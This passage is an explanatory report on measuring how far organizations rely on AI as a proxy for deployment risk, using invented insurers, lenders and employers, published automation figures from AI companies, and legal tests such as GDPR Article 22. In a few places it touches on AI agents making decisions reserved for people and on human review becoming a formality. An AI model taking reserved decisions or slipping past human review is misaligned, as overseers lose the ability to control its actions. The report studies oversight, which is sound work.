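# Measuring organizational reliance on AI as a proxy for deployment risk

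## What reliance on AI means and what a proxy for risk must do

Organizational reliance on AI is the extent to which an organization's decisions and work depend on the outputs of an AI system. Some researchers and regulators propose using it as a proxy for deployment risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm from using a given AI system in a given organization. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. Assessing reliance involves examining the people and procedures around the model, whereas the more familiar way to judge AI risk is to test model capability, or what the model itself can do.

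Alder and Birch are two invented home insurers of the same size. Each receives 10,000 claims a month, and each has bought the same AI system, which reads the claim, the photographs and the policy and proposes a payment. Both companies run every claim through it, so their usage figures match. At Alder, which has kept all its adjusters, an adjuster works out a payment for each claim before opening the system's proposal, then resolves any difference. Birch has let most of its adjusters go. Its system pays the 8,000 claims under $5,000 by itself. Clerks approve the other 2,000, with the proposed amount already filled in and about ninety seconds for each.

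Suppose the system gets 2% of claims wrong. Each company then receives 200 bad proposals a month. Alder's adjusters catch 150 of them. At Birch, 160 are for small claims and are paid without review, and the clerks catch 10 of the remaining 40.

| Term | Meaning | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Whether and how often an organization uses an AI system, regardless of how much rests on its output | 10,000 claims a month | 10,000 claims a month |
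| Reliance | How far decisions and work rest on the output | Adjusters form their own view first | For most claims, the output is the decision |
| Dependence | Reliance that the organization could not give up without serious loss of function | Without the system, a slower week | Without the system, most claims stop |
| Overreliance | Acting on an output that is wrong | 50 wrong payments a month | 190 wrong payments a month |
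| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the system will help | Adjusters think well of it | Clerks have their doubts |
| Autonomy | How far the system operates without human involvement | It proposes | It pays small claims itself |

As the trust row shows, staff can rely heavily on a system they doubt, or rely little on one they trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and they argue that trust guides reliance without determining it, because workload and time pressure also affect it. Birch's clerks can doubt the system and still approve its figures, because ninety seconds gives them little time to do anything else. Alder's adjusters can think highly of the system after years of comparing its proposals with their own, and still do their own calculations. A staff survey about trust would therefore rank the two insurers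 in the wrong order for reliance. Something similar happens in real companies. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, cites a finding by the software research group DORA that about 30% of developers trust AI output "a little" or "not at all", and describes employers who push reluctant staff to use AI more. Adoption can rise in such a company while trust stays the same.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Their definition is wider than the one in the table because it includes giving the system a task that nobody should have given it. An auditor can more easily use the narrower definition, since its cases can be counted, at least where someone later establishes the right answer. They also distinguish overreliance from overdependence,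 a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgment, and note that either can occur without the other. For example, Birch could use a flawless model for five years, never act on a wrong output, and still be unable to settle a claim without it.

Birch's dependence also varies with substitutability, which is how easily an organization can replace an AI component with another supplier's component, a simpler system or people. If Birch could switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, it would rely heavily on AI without depending much on its current model.

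*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the level of autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By this definition, Birch's system has little autonomy over the 2,000 larger claims, because a clerk approves each one. But if the clerks change almost nothing, Birch relies on the system for those claims nearly as much as for the small ones.

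### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

AI researchers often use "hazard" and "risk" as if they were the same word. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) keeps the older engineering distinction, in which a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm and a risk takes in how probable and how severe that harm is. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break risk down further:

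Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact; the formula is not meant for calculating a numerical result. For example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from where people live (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). A longer version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident.

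The scheme resembles the vocabulary of disaster planning. *Vulnerability* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), defines the term as the conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts, and lists coping capacity as its counterpart. Writers on AI have borrowed these terms but don't agree on who or what is vulnerable. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) applies "vulnerability" to the AI system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies it to affected people, through attributes such as ethnicity, economic conditions and education, and adds "response" as a fourth factor.

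To study reliance, it is useful to define hazard, exposure and vulnerability in relation to the organization. Hazard is what can go wrong with the AI, such as misjudging water damage or becoming unavailable when the supplier's servers go down. Exposure is how much the organization depends on the AI's output. Vulnerability is how badly the organization copes when something does go wrong, so it includes the ability to cope, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list as a separate factor. The harm may still fall on someone else, such as a Birch customer whose claim for a hole in the roof is wrongly refused.

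Four parts of reliance recur in attempts to measure it, and each affects exposure, vulnerability or both. Decision share, the fraction of an organization's decisions that an AI system makes or largely determines, measures exposure. Checking by people reduces exposure, because an error that an adjuster catches never becomes a payment. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count monitoring as a way to reduce exposure. Vulnerability depends on fallback capacity, which is how much of the required work the organization can still do, and for how long, when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Skill loss, a fall in what people can do unaided after a period of working with AI, affects both factors. An adjuster who is out of practice is slower to take over and worse at spotting a bad figure, so exposure can gradually rise while the decision share stays flat.

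None of the four is a measure of hazard. If Birch used AI only to route incoming mail, the system might make every routing decision and still do very little damage. Hazard can also change while reliance stays the same. If the supplier shipped an update that raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, Alder's adjusters would see the gap between their own figures and the system's on the first morning. Birch would pay 800 small claims wrongly in a month and find out from the complaints.

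A large survey shows how experts already connect reliance with risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks anonymously over three rounds. It defined exposure as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems", which is close to reliance as defined here. The specialists gave lower vulnerability ratings to sectors where AI has spread less, such as agriculture and accommodation. One participant saw the greatest vulnerability "where AI is deeply embedded in critical decision-making". This comment supports using reliance as a proxy for risk, though it is a judgment and not a measurement.

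The same panel ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but 8th when participants picked their top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own expertise, or that the severity scale may miss part of what worries them. The second explanation seems plausible for organizations like Birch. The scale's top level is more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a low but steady rate of wrong decisions at one company would never come near that.

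The worry is much older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at control rooms in process plants, where operators had gone from running the process to watching a computer run it. Their skills faded from lack of practice, yet they had to take over when something was wrong with the plant, which called for more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She added that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because they seldom need a human. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) observed that most writing on automation was about technical issues, and they supplied terms for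 human use of automation that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, disuse is neglect of automation that would help, and abuse is the decision of designers and managers to automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Birch's ninety-second limit could reasonably count as abuse.

### Why anyone wants a proxy

Testing the model instead of measuring reliance would miss the difference in risk between Alder and Birch. They run the same model, so their benchmark scores would be identical, but Birch would still make 140 more wrong payments every month. Reid and colleagues point out that AI developers usually use "evaluation" to mean a technical assessment of performance, often against narrow benchmarks, while risk managers use it to mean a decision about whether a particular risk is acceptable. That decision requires knowledge of the deployment.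 The guide by Reid and colleagues does not assess impact because so much depends on the specific use and on the organization's appetite for risk.

The other alternative is to count the harm. That works for car crashes, which are frequent, visible and quickly reported, but harm from AI inside institutions tends to be none of these. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes the consequences of AI failure as often deferred, dispersed and filtered through the institution that used the system. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using an algorithm to flag suspect childcare-benefit claims, and the parliamentary inquiry into the wrongful accusations did not report until 2020. Reporters documented bias against women in Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, but Frimpong found no independently verified account of how exposure to the tool's scores affected the company's later hiring.

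Incident databases fill part of the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, and counted a case as overreliance only when all three models labeled it that way. The number of such incidents grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade from 2015. But incident databases can't be used to calculate how often reliance on AI leads to an incident, because they don't record the times people relied on it and nothing happened. They also include only incidents that somebody noticed.

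Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence of harm from overreliance on language models, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure it. But the evidence would also be thin if the harm were rare, so the lack of evidence is a good reason to measure reliance but doesn't justify assuming that the harm is common. They have a stronger reply to those who expect better models to solve the problem, which is that the remaining errors become harder to detect as outputs grow more convincing. Whether reliance predicts harm better than capability does is a separate empirical question.

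### What a proxy must do

A usable proxy must be valid, meaning it captures what it is meant to capture. Token counts fail this test. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies use to meter usage, and many firms track them because the counts are easy to collect. As Conaway notes, a raw token count measures only input. It would give Alder and Birch the same score.

A proxy must also be reliable, meaning that repeated or independent measurements of the same thing should agree. (In engineering, reliability instead refers to how seldom a machine fails.) Suppose two auditors measure Birch's decision share from the same month of records. One counts the claims that the system paid without a clerk and gets 80%. The other counts every claim in which the system's figure went out unchanged. Clerks altered 100 figures that month, so this auditor gets 99%. Neither made a mistake, but they disagree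 because they had no common rule for when a decision belongs to the AI.

A measure can also get worse once it has consequences. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 was responding to monetary measures that broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law this popular wording in 1997.

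Technology companies provided a new example in 2026. According to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026), a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they consumed. Amazon staff reportedly ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several said they feared managers were watching anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies soon dropped the tracking, and that an Amazon senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". If a ranking with no official stakes can distort behavior this much, companies will have a far stronger incentive to manipulate a number that decides their regulatory burden.

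That pressure would probably push organizations the other way, toward looking less reliant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The strong form becomes more likely when that gap is occasionally very large.

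Both forms could occur at Birch if a regulator let the system pay at most 50% of claims without human approval. In the weak form, Birch would assign clerks to click "approve" on another 3,000 small claims. The share paid without approval would drop from 80% to 50%, but the same wrong payments would go out. In the other form, Birch would take those clerks from the few employees who still practice settling claims by hand, so its fallback capacity would shrink and the risk would go up while the reported number improved.

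Last, a proxy needs a known relation to harm. A third insurer might use AI to settle thousands of claims for spoiled freezer food after power cuts, all at a flat $200. Even if auditors measured its decision share accurately, agreed with one another and found no sign of gaming, the figure of nearly 100% would be almost useless for judging danger. A system that decides 5% of an insurer's cases could do much more harm if those cases are policy cancellations. To establish the relation, someone has to find real organizations that run similar models, as Alder and Birch do, but rely on them to different degrees, and record what goes wrong at each.

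## Decision share: counting how much an AI decides

Decision share is the fraction of decisions that an AI system makes or largely determines. To calculate it, an evaluator has to choose what counts as a decision, when to attribute a decision to the AI, and whether to weight all decisions equally. Birch's two auditors got 80% and 99% from the same month of records because they differed on just one of these choices.

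### One lender, several shares

Cedar, a hypothetical lender, receives 1,000 applications a month. Of these, 900 are for personal loans averaging $5,000, which an AI system approves or refuses by itself. The other 100 are for business loans averaging $400,000, for which the system drafts a recommendation and a loan officer decides. The AI's decision share is 90% by number of applications but about 10% by money requested, because personal loans make up only $4.5 million of the $44.5 million requested each month.

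Suppose the officers adopt the system's recommendation unchanged for 80 of the 100 business loans, and that these are of average size. An analyst who credits those 80 decisions to the AI gets very different results:

| What counts as the AI's decision | Share by number | Share by money |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | 90% | 10% |
| The system decides alone, or an officer adopts its recommendation unchanged | 98% | 82% |

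Cedar's chief executive could tell investors that AI drives 98% of lending decisions and tell a regulator that people control 90% of the money, and both statements would have some basis.

The 82% is the least reliable number in the table. An officer who leaves a recommendation unchanged may have approved it without much scrutiny, or may have assessed the application independently and reached the same answer, as Alder's adjusters often do. An AI "largely determined" a decision if a different output would probably have changed it, and a record of agreement can't show that. There is some reason to suspect a lack of scrutiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, cites an older argument from the economics of organizations that people in charge tend to approve the options and recommendations their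 subordinates prepare. Statutes draw their own lines between advice and decision.

The denominator is just as flexible. Each application at Cedar involves four steps: confirming identity, checking for fraud, estimating income, and approving or refusing. The system performs all four for personal loans but only the first two for business loans. If every step counts as a decision, the AI makes 3,800 of 4,000, or 95%. An analyst could instead count the policy decisions behind the individual ones. Cedar's credit committee meets every quarter to set the level of default risk above which the system must refuse a personal loan. On one view, the committee makes a single decision that settles 2,700 applications, and the system only carries it out. That view is convincing if the system applies a short list of rules, but less so if it estimates default risk from hundreds of variables in a way nobody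 on the committee could reproduce.

Weighting decisions by money counts only the lender's losses, though it seems to keep small decisions from swamping large ones. A bad business loan could cost Cedar $400,000. Wrongly refusing a personal loan costs Cedar some interest, but the applicant may have needed the money to fix the car she drives to work. Weighting by stakes would include her loss, but stakes have no natural unit, so someone has to decide which decisions are serious. For measuring deployment risk, an explicit list of serious decisions that people can debate is probably better than a precise percentage that gives every decision the same weight.

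### Automation levels

People and AI can share a decision in many ways, and a count that assigns each decision to one or the other doesn't record them. Automation levels instead grade AI involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. The research group Epoch AI has proposed a six-level scale for AI research and development (R&D), from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human intervention. The scale resembles the one carmakers use for self-driving.

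AL3 and AL4 matter most at present. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), the AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4 ("AI leads"), the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, redirects it when needed and approves the result.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data improves a model. At AL3, the researcher chooses the data and the comparison, has the AI write the code for each stage, and decides when the results are good enough. At AL4, the researcher types the question and gets back a finished experiment with a graph. The AI now makes dozens of small decisions that the researcher used to make, such as which examples to discard and how many times to repeat the run. The researcher can approve the graph without knowing what the AI discarded.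 Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition of "leads" does not require understanding.

The scale grades tasks, so the share of work at AL4 only approximates decision share. That share also depends on habits that an outsider may not notice. Cedar's business loans would be at AL4 if officers read and approve the system's finished recommendation, but at AL3 if they ask the system for a cash-flow analysis and write the recommendation themselves. The software and job titles could be the same in both cases.

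### Anthropic's shares in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful case because it has published several different shares for its own work. In June 2026, the company said Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

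The share of work that Claude leads is much lower but has risen much faster. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Including work at the "AI collaborates" level brings the August figure to more than 90%. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

AI's formal share of the most consequential decisions appears to be zero. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that senior people, including chief executives and safety committees, still make the go/no-go decisions at frontier AI companies, such as whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a post about its own research, likewise says that people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

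Anthropic's decision share could therefore be over 90%, about a quarter or zero, and the right figure depends on the harm in question. The share of code written by AI is the relevant figure for subtle bugs in the company's software, because every line contains small choices that a person may never have considered. For the release of a dangerous model, it matters most who authorizes releases, and then who prepared the evidence for them.

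#### Who did the rating

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements for the public: the amount of R&D that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), and the allocation of computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, explains how Anthropic arrived at its figure for the first. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026, extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

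The grader therefore came from the same family as the model that did the work. Using a separate model for grading offers some protection, but two Claude models could easily make the same mistake about what counts as leading. The records may also be lopsided, because an agent's transcript includes everything it does, while a researcher can abandon a bad idea without leaving any record. This would tend to inflate the AI's share. A simple test of reliability would be to have the staff who did the work grade a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades, then compare the two sets.

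Staff surveys have their own problems, but they offer a useful comparison. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work. They could fully delegate only up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. The 20% figure is closer to decision share than the 60% figure, which measures adoption.

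Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor figures like these. That should help, but Pistillo and colleagues caution that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped partway through.

#### When the work itself changes

Comparisons over time are also difficult. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because it ignores how having AI changes what work a company does.

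For example, suppose Cedar starts using its system to review 9,000 existing customers every month and decide which should get an unsolicited loan offer. Nobody did this before, because it would have taken too many people. The AI's share by number rises from 90% to 99%, yet people still make every decision they made last month. Something similar may be happening in AI research, where agents make it easy to run experiments that nobody would have bothered with. Part of the rise from 1% to 26% could come from such new work.

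The objection has limits, though, because new decisions can do harm as well as old ones. If Cedar's 9,000 offers go to people who can't afford the loans, it won't matter much that no employee used to make that decision. So a rising share can reflect a real increase in exposure even when people have handed no decisions over to the AI. But it can't show that people have lost control of something they used to control. To find that out, an auditor would have to follow a fixed set of decisions over time.

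### Asking about particular decisions

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for AI companies, two of which get close to the question of who decides. Metric #7 is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power among teams, or deploying a model. For each decision or category of decisions, researchers would tick every statement that applies:

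- AI generated the initial options from which people chose.
- AI provided analysis or summarized data that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documentation.
- AI made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes.
- AI flagged a risk or concern that changed the decision.

They would then rate how crucial the AI's involvement was overall and describe what kind of oversight people exercised over it.

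The list captures influence that a count of approvals would miss. Suppose five executives vote on whether to release a new model. Formally, AI's share of that decision is zero. But if an AI system ran the safety tests, summarized the results, wrote the memo and came up with the only three options the executives could vote on, it may have shaped the outcome more than any of them.

The survey should be fairly easy to run, since a company could attach it to the sign-off that a large training run already needs. Defining the decisions is harder, and Chan and colleagues rate the metric's overall feasibility as low to moderate. They also admit that the answers would be subjective and that researchers might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. Few people would want to put in writing that they approved an expensive training run because Claude recommended it. The metric also doesn't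 measure whether the decisions were good, so a company that leaves many decisions to an excellent system could get the same score as one that leaves them to a poor system.

Metric #14 is a list of the actions that AI systems may take and the human approval each one needs, if any. Examples include changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model and accessing sensitive data. At Cedar, the entry for personal loans would be "no review" and the entry for business loans "officer approval". The list is more feasible than the survey because any organization that uses AI agents already has to decide what those agents can do. It also leaves less room for opinion.

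But the list records policy, and practice can differ. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or the required approval may be perfunctory, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Birch's larger claims would appear on its list under "clerk approval", which is accurate but leaves out the ninety seconds. Comparing companies would also be hard, because entries must be specific enough to be meaningful at one company but general enough to make sense at another. The list also does not account for the AI's reliability, although a highly reliable system may need less supervision.

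The two metrics work better together. If the list shows that training runs require human approval, but the survey shows that people nearly always adopt the AI's recommendation unchanged, an auditor knows to examine how carefully people review those recommendations. Both metrics depend on the company's honesty. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that third parties corroborate the results or collect the data themselves. A company that sells AI also has commercial reasons to overstate how much work its own staff hand over to it.

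### When volume stops being informative

OpenAI has also published the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organization, which was 3.1 in September 2026 and 5.7 in November. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against concluding that research has become three times faster. The ratio measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they discover. In a November follow-up post, OpenAI lists agent usage under "inputs", separately from "outputs" such as experiments.

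The ratio is an even weaker guide to decisions. A researcher who sets ten agents to work on a question instead of one has increased the agent workdays tenfold but may not have handed over any more decisions. The ratio can also rise much faster than the agents' share of all workdays. When it went from 3.1 to 1 to 5.7 to 1, the amount of agent work per person nearly doubled, but the agents' share rose only from 76% to 85%.

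Pistillo and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. Existing metrics, such as the share of code, the volume of code and the workday ratio, measure how much work agents do. Their relation to research progress is uncertain, and they have either reached their ceiling or soon will. The report gives the example of OpenAI's machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. Around 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Any human contribution measured by volume is negligible next to that output, even if a person chose the problem and decided when to stop.

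When AI's share of the work nears 100%, it can help to look at the share people still do. When Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from 80% to 90%, the human share fell by half. A later rise from 90% to 99% would look modest on a chart but would cut the human share by another nine-tenths. It then matters which tasks are left. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost everything except one activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically and still barely register in the metrics. People seem to delay a good deal of work now. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This is evidence that people still direct the work, but the delay also creates a strong commercial reason to involve them less.

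An average share doesn't show how AI-led tasks are distributed across projects. Suppose a company has four research projects of equal size, and AI leads about a quarter of the tasks. Those tasks might be spread evenly, so that people handle most of the steps in every project. Or AI could lead every task in one project and none in the other three. The overall share is the same, but in the second case AI plans the experiments, runs them and interprets the results, while people only supervise. If its reasoning goes wrong at the start, there is no later human-led step where someone might notice.

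Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They also want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion, which decisions are reserved for people, and every case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway. These disclosures seem more useful than a more precise figure for the share of code written by AI. An agent that can choose its own experiments but has to ask before using any computing power can do much less on its own than one with a large computing budget, though both might be graded AL4. Some companies still have no list of reserved decisions. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but as of the Apollo report it had not said which.

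### What usage logs leave out

AI suppliers hold a different kind of evidence, the records of what their customers ask for. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts these interactions into two types. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes "augmentation" as working with Claude on a task, asking it to explain something or seeking its feedback, and "automation" as handing over a whole task with minimal back-and-forth.

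The first report found 57% augmentation and 43% automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that the differences between the two were "subtle and emerging". Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reported in September that 77% of usage by businesses that connect Claude to their own software involved automation. Anthropic's January 2026 report again found that augmentation made up just over half of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, while automation dominated the business traffic.

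Logs cover a huge number of interactions and record what people did, so they don't depend on employees' memory or candor. But the 77% is not an estimate of the decision share of a typical business.

Logs don't show what happens to the output. When Cedar's software sends Claude a loan application and receives the word "approve", the money might go out within seconds, or an officer might ignore the answer. The log entry would be identical, and the Index would count both as automation. The Index could also understate Claude's influence. If an officer spent an hour discussing a business loan with Claude and then did exactly what it suggested, the conversation would look like augmentation, although Claude may well have determined the decision.

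The logs also contain only the tasks that people brought to Claude, so they can't show how many decisions an organization made without it. If Cedar sent Claude ten applications a month and settled the other 990 by hand, all of its Claude usage could be automation even though its decision share was only 1%. Anthropic (2026) describes the data as conversations on Claude.ai, mostly from consumers, and traffic through its own programming interface, mostly from businesses. If a company also used a rival's model, the data would cover only part of its AI use.

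The Index was designed to measure how people use Claude across the economy, and none of this makes it a bad measure of that. An auditor could get much closer to decision share by matching each output in a supplier's logs with what followed in the customer's own records of loans, payments or code changes. Normally, only the customer would have both the logs and the records.

### Figures without limits

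Measuring decision share accurately would still not establish how much AI decision-making is too much. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold for its automation metrics at which it would limit anything. Claude's share of led work could rise from 26% to 60% without triggering any consequence tied to that number.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for automated R&D, but these concern effects and capabilities. Chan and colleagues describe Anthropic's threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that would help as much as giving each of its researchers a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. People can easily disagree about whether a model has crossed thresholds like these. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's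 Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A limit on decision share would be easier to check but harder to justify. Nobody has shown that a lab with a 40% decision share is more dangerous than one with 30%, and the difference in risk would surely depend on which tasks made up the extra 10 points. Letting AI lead the design of the tests that its successor must pass seems riskier than letting it lead work on making code run faster. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who distrusts precise limits in general and says that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it.

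Their own proposal doesn't use a percentage. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This wouldn't limit how much the AI decides, as long as someone still understands the result.

Governments have so far shown more interest in disclosure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic has done voluntarily.

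## Legal tests for when a decision rests on an AI output

In hiring, lending and public services, some governments already impose legal duties that depend on how much a decision relies on AI. The EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, by contrast, is based on the computing power used in training. Each of the four tests below defines the degree of reliance with a phrase rather than a percentage.

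| Test | Who must comply | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU, 2018) | Most organizations that handle personal data | "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | A ban in principle, with exceptions |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (US, April 2025) | Federal agencies | The output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring |
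| Local Law 144 (New York City, enforced since July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | A yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, from January 2027) | Organizations that make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | The output is "a non-de minimis factor" and "affects the outcome" | Notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and a right to ask for human review |

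Elm, a hypothetical employer, receives 1,000 job applications a month. An AI system scores each one and recommends 100 people for interview and 900 for rejection. A recruiter sees the score beside the CV and makes the decision. She follows the recommendation 970 times (97%) but is always free not to. As with Cedar's loan officers, her rate of agreement doesn't show what she would have decided without the score, which has to be measured in other ways.

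### "Solely" and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, statutes and explicit consent. Read literally, "solely" would exclude any decision involving a person, so Elm could avoid the article by having someone click "reject". European data protection authorities ruled out that reading in guidelines they finalized in 2018, which require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Elm's recruiter has the authority, but whether her involvement is meaningful depends on what she does with the CV.

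The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) widened the test in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a customer with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22".

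The CJEU also observed that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", which is the closest the judgment comes to giving a number. The court took this from the referring German court's description, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not measure it.

Elm's 97% seems to fit "almost all", but it could describe two different practices. If the recruiter's 30 departures were all high scorers she turned down, then she rejected all 900 low scorers. If they were all low scorers she invited, then 30 people got interviews despite their low scores. The first pattern is closer to the SCHUFA facts. It also matters who produces the score. If an outside vendor scores the applicants for Elm, the vendor's scoring could count as the decision. If Elm runs the software itself, a rejected applicant would probably have to show that the recruiter's review was a formality.

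### "A principal basis"

Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, covers only federal agencies, so this example assumes the recruiter works at one. The memorandum uses the phrase "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so an AI output can share that role with other evidence. It sets no minimum share. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, so the recruiter's freedom to disagree with the output would not by itself rule out that classification.

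The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including screening for federal jobs. The agency's screening would therefore be presumed high-impact. Its officials could still conclude that the CV was the principal basis and the score only confirmed it. Agreement of 97% would make that conclusion harder to believe, but the agency itself makes the initial judgment.

### How heavily New York City weights a score

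New York's rule is the most precise of the four. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specified that an employer "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion if it does one of these things:

- It relies solely on the AI output.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

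Elm could say that its recruiter gives the score, experience and qualifications equal weight, so the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion. If she also considers the other two and never lets the score overrule them, the law wouldn't apply, regardless of her 97% rate of agreement.

A criterion's formal weight can also misrepresent how much it affects the decision. Suppose Elm uses a formula that gives 30% to the AI score and 35% each to experience and qualifications. Nearly all applicants meet the job's requirements, so their marks for experience and qualifications all fall between 70 and 75, while their AI scores run from 10 to 95. Experience and qualifications together can move an applicant's total by at most 3.5 points, but the AI score can move it by 25.5, so the criterion with the lowest weight would decide most of the ranking. If the recruiter uses no formula, an inspector can't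 check the weights because they are only in her head.

### Colorado's presumption

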